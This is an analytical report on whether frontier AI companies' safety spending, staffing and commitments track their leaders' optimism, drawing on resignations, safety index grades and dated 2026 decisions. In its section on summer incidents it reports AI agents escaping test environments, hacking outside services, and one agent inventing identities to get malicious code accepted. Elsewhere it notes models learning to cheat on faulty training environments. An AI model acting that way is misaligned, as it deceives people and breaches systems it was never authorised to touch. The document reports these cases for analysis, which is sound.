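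Developers do not appear to publish their red-teaming budgets, and the survey included no question about them. OpenAI mentioned a $2 million fund for outside research on AI and mental health. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, but protection against AI's risks is only one of the causes this will fund, so the total does not show how much is spent on testing.

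A safety budget could be a misleading measure of safety work in any case. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards, with hundreds of people taking part. By January 2027, it hopes to have a largely automated internal method that finds more weaknesses than all of them combined. If it succeeds, it could pay outsiders less while testing more thoroughly. Some costly precautions also never appear in a safety budget. Gan reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with the models' abilities. The delays presumably cost it sales.

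### Published safety research

Published papers are easier to count than staff or chips. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80, or fewer than three a month for the three companies combined.

Counts of formal safety papers have become less informative as companies publish in other ways. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now shares unfinished safety research on a blog it launched in December 2025. A count of formal papers could therefore fall while the total amount of published research grew. Papers also vary in cost, since one may take a week and another a year. In addition, a company may withhold its most useful findings to keep them from attackers.

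If public statements replace spending on work that outsiders cannot see, the fact that a company regularly publishes papers would be weak evidence that it had not cut its internal testing.

### Promises and deadlines

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test their systems internally and externally before release. A 2025 study scored 16 companies on how well their conduct matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average there was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

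The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a zero for security may mean that a company neglected it or that it kept its defences secret for good reason. Neither the commitments nor the White House accord of September 2026 sets an amount of spending, so a company could satisfy either with a small team. Gan notes that the accord also does not specify any computing power for safety research.

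Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is more useful because it gives deadlines and records when the company changes them. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had begun two "moonshot" projects on unusually strong security. On May 5 it moved the deadline for their first phase from May 15 to September 30. It said it had moved the resources to a broader set of security improvements, due by July 2027, that it expected to do more for safety in the near term. It had also begun to doubt that isolated computer networks, one of the ideas under study, would be practical within a year or two.

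A researcher who followed only the moonshot projects would have recorded a cut, but the resources went to other safety work and the total may not have changed. The roadmap gives no staff numbers or budgets, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of how much it moved.

Anthropic also dropped a goal in May. After finishing an internal report on how long to keep users' data, it had promised to set a new target or announce that it would not. It chose not to set one, and said that other internal processes would keep the work moving. Anthropic publishes its goals partly because it thinks public deadlines help departments coordinate. This decision suggests that it sees those deadlines as one source of pressure among several.

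Dated changes like these could help test the critics' claim. If several developers recorded them, researchers could check whether safety deadlines slip more often in the months after leaders become more hopeful. The researchers would need many changes to learn much, and companies would have to include the embarrassing ones. All of Anthropic's full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, which makes it somewhat harder for the company to leave those out.

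### Deciding what counts as safety

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and also makes it more helpful to paying customers. The security goals in Anthropic's roadmap would help keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments. They would also protect the company's most valuable asset, so even an owner with no interest in public safety would pay for some of them.

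This overlap between safety and commercial aims affects policy as well as accounting. Gan compared two regulators who decide how a developer should divide its computing power. One knows how safety research works, and the other must decide before finding out. If safety work does not also advance capability, not knowing adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, for the main budget in the model. If it might, not knowing can add as much as 5.9 points. The informed regulator would know that safety research was also bringing better models sooner, and could therefore require more of it.

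Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, seek a definition that still works if companies adjust or redescribe their projects to avoid the capabilities label. They would count doubtful cases as capability research, because they aim to slow AI progress and think a missed capability project would do more harm than a mislabelled safety project. They treat work that needs little computing power as negligible.

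The first rule would understate safety work, and the second would leave out people who interview testers or argue for a delay. If the undercount stayed constant, researchers could still see whether the figure rose or fell after leaders changed their tone. But if companies renamed projects in response to the definition, the recorded trend would reflect the renaming rather than changes in safety investment.

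Reorganisations also distort headcounts. When a company closes a safety team and moves its members into general research, the team's headcount falls to zero, whether the researchers carry on as before or spend most of their time on the next product. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies to count each person once, by main team. Under that rule, the survey would miss ten product-team engineers who each spend 40 percent of the week on safety, which is equivalent to four full-time jobs.

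Researchers could address this by reporting two totals. The narrow total would include only work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model can help build weapons. The broad total would add security, content filters and training that also improves the product. If both fell after a company's leaders became more optimistic, the finding would hardly depend on the definition. If only the narrow total fell, the company might have moved its safety staff towards commercially useful work.

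### Disclosed, reported and missing figures

The table sorts the main figures by who supplied them.

| Measure | Disclosed by developers | Reported or estimated by others | Apparently undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Z.ai: "10+" | OpenAI: about 16 working on long-term dangers in 2024 | Current totals at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Computing power for safety | Anthropic: about 6% of research computing in one week of July 2026 | OpenAI: never close to the pledged 20%, according to *Fortune*'s sources | Shares at other developers, and trends at all of them |
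| Computing power for all research | Anthropic: part of the 73% or more that did not serve paying customers in early 2026 | OpenAI: about half of computing spending in 2025 | How much of it was for safety |
| Testing time | OpenAI: two to three weeks for the outside tester with the longest access | OpenAI: less than a week for some testers of o3 | A consistent series for any developer |
| Outside testers | Names from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | – | What the companies pay them |
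| Red-teaming budget | – | – | All developers |
| Safety papers | Each company's own publications | 80 from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Research that companies keep internal |

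## Departures and testimony of safety staff

Developers publish few figures on safety spending, so outsiders have learned much of what they know about it from employees, especially those who resigned publicly. Those who resigned know the companies from the inside, but their views may not be typical, because most of their colleagues stayed.

### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, led the Superalignment team, to which the company had pledged 20 percent of its computing power. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team almost immediately. Leike said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had reached a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). According to Lawfare, he also wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Altman replied that Leike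 was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had resigned in April. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, he told Goldman (2024) that the company was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) but unready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what staff could publish. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

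Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* mentions limits on publishing as one of his reasons. OpenAI also closed his team, and the safety researcher Rosie Campbell then resigned. Futurism reports that she cited Brundage's exit and said some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

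### Resignations in 2026

At least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and of several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI also disbanded its small Mission Alignment team that month, which it described as routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and left in July.

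Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI reorganised again in July, putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left after the change, though it may not have been his reason for leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Such a merger could give safety staff more influence over research, or it could make it easier for a manager facing a launch date to overrule them.

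The resignation that attracted the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on September 8. He worked on the early stages of training models, not on a safety team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to behave less responsibly.

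Coxon mainly complained about what he expected to happen. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Within days, though, Dario Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Amodei still planned to keep building.

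David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him saying that his colleagues "try to make good choices" but that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly, as nuclear plants do, and to have enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

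OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It had also cancelled a model launch that week after the model failed its safety tests.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026. These cases need separate treatment because the company chose who left and the reasons are disputed. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They called this a pretext and said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They also feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, which the company denied.

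Achiam, the former chief futurist, took a middle position. According to 爱范儿, he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI did not resolve that question in its public statement.

Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three fired researchers warned their dismissal could have a "chilling" effect on other employees. If they are right, employees may complain less in public even if conditions get worse. They would stay silent because they feared losing their jobs, which could happen without leaders saying anything hopeful.

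### Why people said they left

The table sorts the ten resignations and exits by the reasons people gave. Three people appear under two types.

| Person | Company and date | Reason or occasion | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Company unready for AGI; safety staff losing influence | Fear of the technology, culture |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Too little computing power; products ahead of safety | Resources, culture |
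| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on publishing | Other |
| Campbell | OpenAI, late 2024 | Brundage's exit and other changes | Culture |
| Adler | OpenAI, announced January 2025 | Race to AGI too risky | Fear of the technology |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure on values; wider crises | Culture, other |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Other |
| Heidecke | OpenAI, July 2026 | Reorganisation | Other |
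| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Race towards superintelligence | Fear of the technology |
| Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Launches too fast for the care needed | Culture |

Of the ten reasons given, five concern culture, three concern fear of the technology and one concerns resources. None is that leaders were too optimistic. Ten people are too few to rule out that some leavers blame optimism, since even a random sample of ten could easily include no one who did if a fifth of all leavers blamed it.

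Robinson comes closest to blaming optimism. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. A company that relies on trial and error must believe that it will survive the errors, and Altman has defended shipping products in order to learn. But Robinson criticised the method itself, which a pessimistic chief executive could also use. Coxon's remark about OpenAI's staff also describes a kind of complacency, though he did not say that their leaders' optimistic talk had caused it.

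Some testimony suggests that optimism does not explain how developers treat safety. When Brundage left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Leike complained about priorities, and leaders can put products first even if they fully accept that the danger is real.

Employees may also struggle to tell whether optimism caused a decision. When a manager refuses a researcher's request for chips, the researcher can only guess whether the manager thought the research was unnecessary or needed the chips for a product.

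### Was the fall in OpenAI's safety staff unusual?

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. He told Goldman that staff had left steadily, with people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. OpenAI replied but did not give its own figure.

People leave every employer, so the fall means little without a normal rate of turnover. Suppose that each of the 30 decides independently, that all are equally likely to go, and that nobody new joins. If a fraction r leaves in a typical year, each person's chance of leaving within eight months is

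1 − (1 − r)^(8/12)

A staff member's chance of leaving within eight months is 13.8 percent when yearly turnover is 20 percent, and 28.9 percent when it is 40 percent. The table gives the chance that at least 14 of the 30 leave.

| Yearly turnover | Within eight months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0015% | 0.09% |
| 40% | 2.9% | 29% |
| 60% | 53% | 95% |

The fall in staff that Kokotajlo described took only about eight months, and even 40 percent annual turnover would rarely produce one that large in that time. Over a full year, it would be quite ordinary at 40 percent turnover but very unlikely at 20 percent.

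Small errors in his estimate would change this conclusion. If "about 30" was really 28 and "about 16" was really 18, the chance of losing at least that many people in eight months at 40 percent annual turnover rises from 2.9 to 27 percent. One departure can also prompt another, as Campbell's resignation shows. If every ten departures prompt three more, and those prompt others at the same rate, ten independent decisions to leave lead to about 14 departures.

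The most useful comparison would be with the departure rate of OpenAI's other researchers over the same eight months, but nobody seems to have published it. If they left just as fast, the cause was probably something general, such as rivals' pay offers or the upheaval after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

A smaller AGI safety group also does not prove that the company had become less safe. Goldman notes that other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of existing models, and that some of the Superalignment team's remaining members moved to teams where they could do similar work. Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the danger from AGI was overhyped, so in their view moving staff to work on present-day harms could be an improvement. Kokotajlo's figure is evidence about one kind of safety investment, which critics of AI companies tend to care about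 most.

### Testimony from people who stayed

Current employees have spoken out together as well as alone. In July 2026, staff at several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the July 28 list of signatories, which had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan reports that the total had passed 1,300 by September.

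Many company leaders signed the statement, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's head of safety, so it is hard to read as a protest by staff against optimistic leaders. Coxon also signed, about six weeks before he resigned. The list includes a recruiter and some sales staff, so it does not measure the opinion of safety researchers in particular. The totals for each company are also weak evidence of whose staff worry most, since Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, many of them in jobs unrelated to AI.

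Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous. Some may simply have valued their privacy. But if the anonymous share at one company rose in similar future statements, that would suggest its staff had become more afraid to speak, particularly if the share at other companies stayed level.

After Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of his account and kept their jobs. Marks wrote that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Feynman found the reverse at NASA, where managers before the Challenger accident put the risk a thousand times lower than working engineers did. If Marks is right, the critics' claim that leaders underestimate the danger fits Anthropic poorly. Like Coxon, Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men's testimony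 points to competition as a confounder. It also agrees with economic models of the race, which predict that people can expect a catastrophe and keep building.

Executives at both companies make one hopeful argument that could affect budgets. Nolan reports that they deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because stronger models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They also hope that powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. A leader who believed this could move computing power from safety research to capability research and regard the move as a safety measure. Marks is much less hopeful about existing methods. He wrote that they "can nudge AIs towards better behavior" but cannot reliably align a model.

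Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers have considerable power over their employers. Few people can do their jobs, and the most sought-after have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI instead attributed its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to a public backlash. Curi's examples concern lobbying, and none shows that staff pressure raised a safety budget.

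### How far to trust those who leave

Suppose half of a company's researchers think it neglects safety, and 30 percent of them leave each year, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Three quarters of those who leave will be critics, although opinion inside the company is evenly divided. People with a grievance are also more likely to write an essay about it, so the public statements will be even more one-sided.

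Other pressures lead departing staff to say less than they think. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign strict non-disparagement agreements. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) lists these agreements among the company's scandals that spring. OpenAI released most former employees from them in May 2024. William Saunders, who had left the Superalignment team that February, at first answered "no comment" when people asked why. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote publicly that OpenAI's complaints about a proposed California safety law did not seem to be in good faith, so it would have been wrong to interpret his earlier silence as contentment.

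Employees who hold shares in their company also have a financial reason to stay quiet, because they lose money if criticism hurts it. Those who have already sold are freer to speak. Commenters quoted by 爱范儿 made this point about Robinson, and some wanted every public resignation to disclose how much stock the writer held. Coxon is a partial exception, because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he still held shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

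Many safety staff who leave go to a competitor. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to do almost the same job. Goldman named ten people who had left OpenAI's safety work, and by July 2026 at least three of them (Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov) had signed "Pacing the Frontier" as Anthropic employees. Working for a competitor gives people a reason to think badly of their former employer, though they may have moved because they already thought badly of it.

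These moves also distort comparisons between companies. If two developers each have 30 safety staff and three people move from one to the other, the second has six more than the first, but the industry total is unchanged. Researchers could mistake this gap for a large difference in how the two companies' leaders value safety.

The most credible testimony is specific and can be checked. Leike's claim that OpenAI refused his team computing power could be checked against records OpenAI holds, and *Fortune*'s anonymous sources gave a similar account. A general claim such as "culture is broken" is much harder to confirm or refute.

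### Departures as a cause

Critics usually treat resignations as a symptom of low safety investment, but resignations can also reduce that investment. Both happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. A shortage of computing power helped drive Leike out, and OpenAI then closed the team once its leaders had gone. It later closed Brundage's team after he left. A budget request needs someone senior to argue for it, and a successor may have less standing. A former senior OpenAI employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, whom the company had removed as head of preparedness, had been the only person there with a safety role who was "empowered at all".

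Departures could also produce the optimism that critics blame for them. Suppose that 20 of a group of 30 are worried about the technology and ten are confident, and that 12 worried and two confident people leave. The group was two-thirds worried and is now evenly split, although nobody has changed their mind. Kokotajlo warned of something similar when he told Goldman that the majority's opinion, together with people's incentives, determines which views seem reasonable inside a company. After such departures, leaders who listen to their staff would hear less alarm, and might sincerely sound more hopeful and approve less money for safety. A study that compared only their speeches and budgets would show more optimism alongside less safety spending, as the critics predict, but would not show that resignations had caused both.

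A public resignation can also increase safety spending. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep their best researchers, and Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that a company's safety record was becoming a way to recruit them. A company that loses someone prominent may hire replacements or give the remaining team more chips to keep others from leaving. Researchers would need monthly figures for safety staff and computing power for at least a year before and after each departure to find out which effect is larger, with the departing person's salary and projects counted separately.

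## Talk and decisions compared across companies and over time

Outsiders have no monthly figures for safety staff and computing power, but they can compare leaders' tone with independent grades of their companies' safety practices, and dated statements with dated decisions.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff gathered public documents and company survey answers up to June 3 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them across experts and then across domains.

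| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Average of the other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | 0.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | 0.00 |

The last column is calculated from the published letter grades. It is a little low, because the institute appears to round grades down.

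At the two extremes, the companies that talked more cautiously scored higher. Anthropic, whose leaders have often warned of catastrophe, came first, and Mistral, whose leaders the reviewers considered the most dismissive of frontier risks, came last. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks had changed after a leadership reshuffle. The clearest exception is xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh even though Elon Musk had personally supported SB 1047, a proposed California safety law. xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey, which may have lowered its score.

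The index partly produces this pattern because it grades public messaging. One indicator covers whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another covers whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, which accounts for about 0.4 of the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral. Leaving out that domain changes the order only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But the reviewers received the evidence on every domain, so a leader's frank warnings could have led them to give the company higher grades in other domains. The institute also relies mainly on public documents, and a company that voices concern publicly probably publishes more of them.

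Nine companies are also very few for a statistical test. Suppose researchers ranked them by how cautious their leaders sound and compared that order with the index. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With nine companies, ρ must reach about 0.70 to pass the usual 5 percent test. If the two rankings match except for xAI, the result could depend on a debatable judgement about Musk. Ranking him as the most cautious leader gives a ρ of 0.65, which fails, while ranking him second gives 0.75, which passes. If the true correlation were 0.5, nine companies would give only about a one in four chance of detecting it. An 80 percent chance would take about 30 companies.

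The index also reports that companies' talk about safety goes further than their actions. It found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Reviewers contrasted Demis Hassabis's statements with the political conduct of Google, which they found "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing a California safety law, and xAI for staying silent on most policy questions while Musk publicly supported SB 1047.

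This finding concerns sincerity more than optimism. Musk's support for regulation expressed worry, and it may have reassured people for that reason. The finding is consistent with companies using grave statements as a substitute for action. It offers little evidence about safety investment, because much of the conduct it covers is lobbying. The institute acknowledges that it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft.

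### Decisions in 2026

Dated events show which came first, the talk or the decision. The table gives four from 2026.

| Date | Talk beforehand | Decision or announcement | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's leaders have warned of catastrophe for years | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Rivals that did not pause would overtake it |
| April | The same | Anthropic moves about 150 engineers to security and related work | Its exposure to attack is growing faster than its defences |
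| July and August | Anthropic and OpenAI endorse the option of a pause, if rivals join | Both pause some training | AI agents broke into outside systems, and a new OpenAI model may be dangerous |
| September | Anthropic says the world would benefit from coordinated pacing | Dario Amodei calls for slower gains in capability | Work on preventing harm needs time to keep up |

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

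Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the company dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also withdrew its promise to make its security strong enough to keep out government hackers regardless of what rivals did, and instead recommended that level of security for the whole industry.

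Competition explains this decision much better than optimistic talk does. Amodei had publicly estimated a substantial chance of catastrophe, and the new policy introduced regular risk reports in which Anthropic could declare the industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The leaders of these four companies differ a good deal in tone, so a shared pressure is a more likely cause than optimism arising separately at each company.

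Companies' stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since any company would rather blame its rivals than admit to complacency. Anthropic's argument also depends on its flattering judgement that it would handle the technology better than whoever overtook it. Researchers who scored its statements for optimism about AI would probably miss this judgement, because it expresses confidence in the company rather than the technology.

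The promise may have been weaker than it looked. The first version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that its existing safeguards stayed in place. If they are right, Anthropic changed its words in February more than its willingness to take risks. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, judges the industry more harshly, saying companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the Future of Life Institute.

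Anthropic gave a second reason, which suggests that a safety promise can itself produce optimism. Under the old policy, concluding that a model had reached a new danger level could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model had not reached it. In the story of the coach company, buying safer coaches gave the owner good grounds for hope. Here the safety commitment would also come before the hopeful assessment, but the assessment could be wrong.

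Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a commitment would have given researchers a figure to compare with its leaders' tone.

### More staff for security in April

Two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic put more people on safety work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of model training to work on safeguards and security. Its product teams stopped developing most new features.

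In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models learn by trial and error. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could check them, and models can learn to cheat on faulty ones. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

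Anthropic's commitment to safety fell in early 2026 if measured by its promises, but rose if measured by its staffing. The rise was partly temporary, because by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

The best explanation for Anthropic's April decisions is that the company was sincerely alarmed by what its new Mythos model could do and what it could attract. Its commercial interest in protecting its models would also have favored those decisions.

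### The summer incidents and the training pauses

Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

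On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by AI agents in its own tests, mostly involving Claude Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

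Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Research on near misses concerns how people interpret a lucky escape, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about this one for about seven months.

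Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August.

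OpenAI also made a rare disclosure of how much computing power a safety measure uses, estimating that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much as the inference being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent it pledged to its Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing power went to monitored inference, so outsiders cannot work out how much went to monitoring. If monitored inference took 30 of every 100 units, for example, monitoring would take six more.

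The incidents probably changed both what leaders said and what their companies spent, which makes them another confounder. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option to slow or pause development. The Future of Life Institute notes that these statements applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together under verifiable terms, and that nobody offered to stop first. Neither company is known to have paused training on these grounds until its models had broken into someone else's systems.

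Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the pauses to "Pacing the Frontier", the staff letter of late July. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. But OpenAI had restricted its models' use of code and internet tools in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident, so its first measures probably did not depend on the letter. The letter may have contributed to the later pauses.

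Commercial motives could have encouraged both pausing and moving quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan writes that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. Announcing a pause also serves as advertising. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

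### Chief executives call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on September 12 that developers must improve their models more slowly. The essay opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, then turns to loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. A simple measure of tone might rate this call to slow the whole industry as neutral because the hopes and warnings cancel out. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies soon joined Amodei's call.

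Amodei asked for slower progress as well as spending on prevention, and slower progress can make safety investment look larger than it is. Suppose a company uses 94 units of research computing power on capabilities and 6 on safety. If it cuts the 94 to 70 and leaves safety alone, the safety share rises from 6 to 7.9 percent, even though the safety researchers get no more computing power. They would still gain time, which was Amodei's purpose, but a study of shares would report an increase in resources.

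At least one change that month was in the opposite direction. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute its usual chance to test the model before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested an earlier Mythos model in April and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This may have been a single decision and not a policy, as The Next Web notes, but it is still evidence against a simple rule that worried leaders seek more outside testing.

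Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposals, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz found it frustrating that Amodei again opened with AI's great potential and asserted, without much argument, that all would go well if everyone did their jobs.

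That kind of optimism might increase safety budgets. Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends on what developers choose to do, so careful training and testing can reduce it. In the model of a company deciding alone, a company that believes this often spends more on safety.

No developer appears to have published the size of its safety staff, or the share of its computing power used for safety, for both the months before these calls and the months after. The calls may have helped companies agree to hold back together, or they may have been statements with no commitment behind them. The White House accord followed within three weeks, but its terms are too loose to show which explanation is right.

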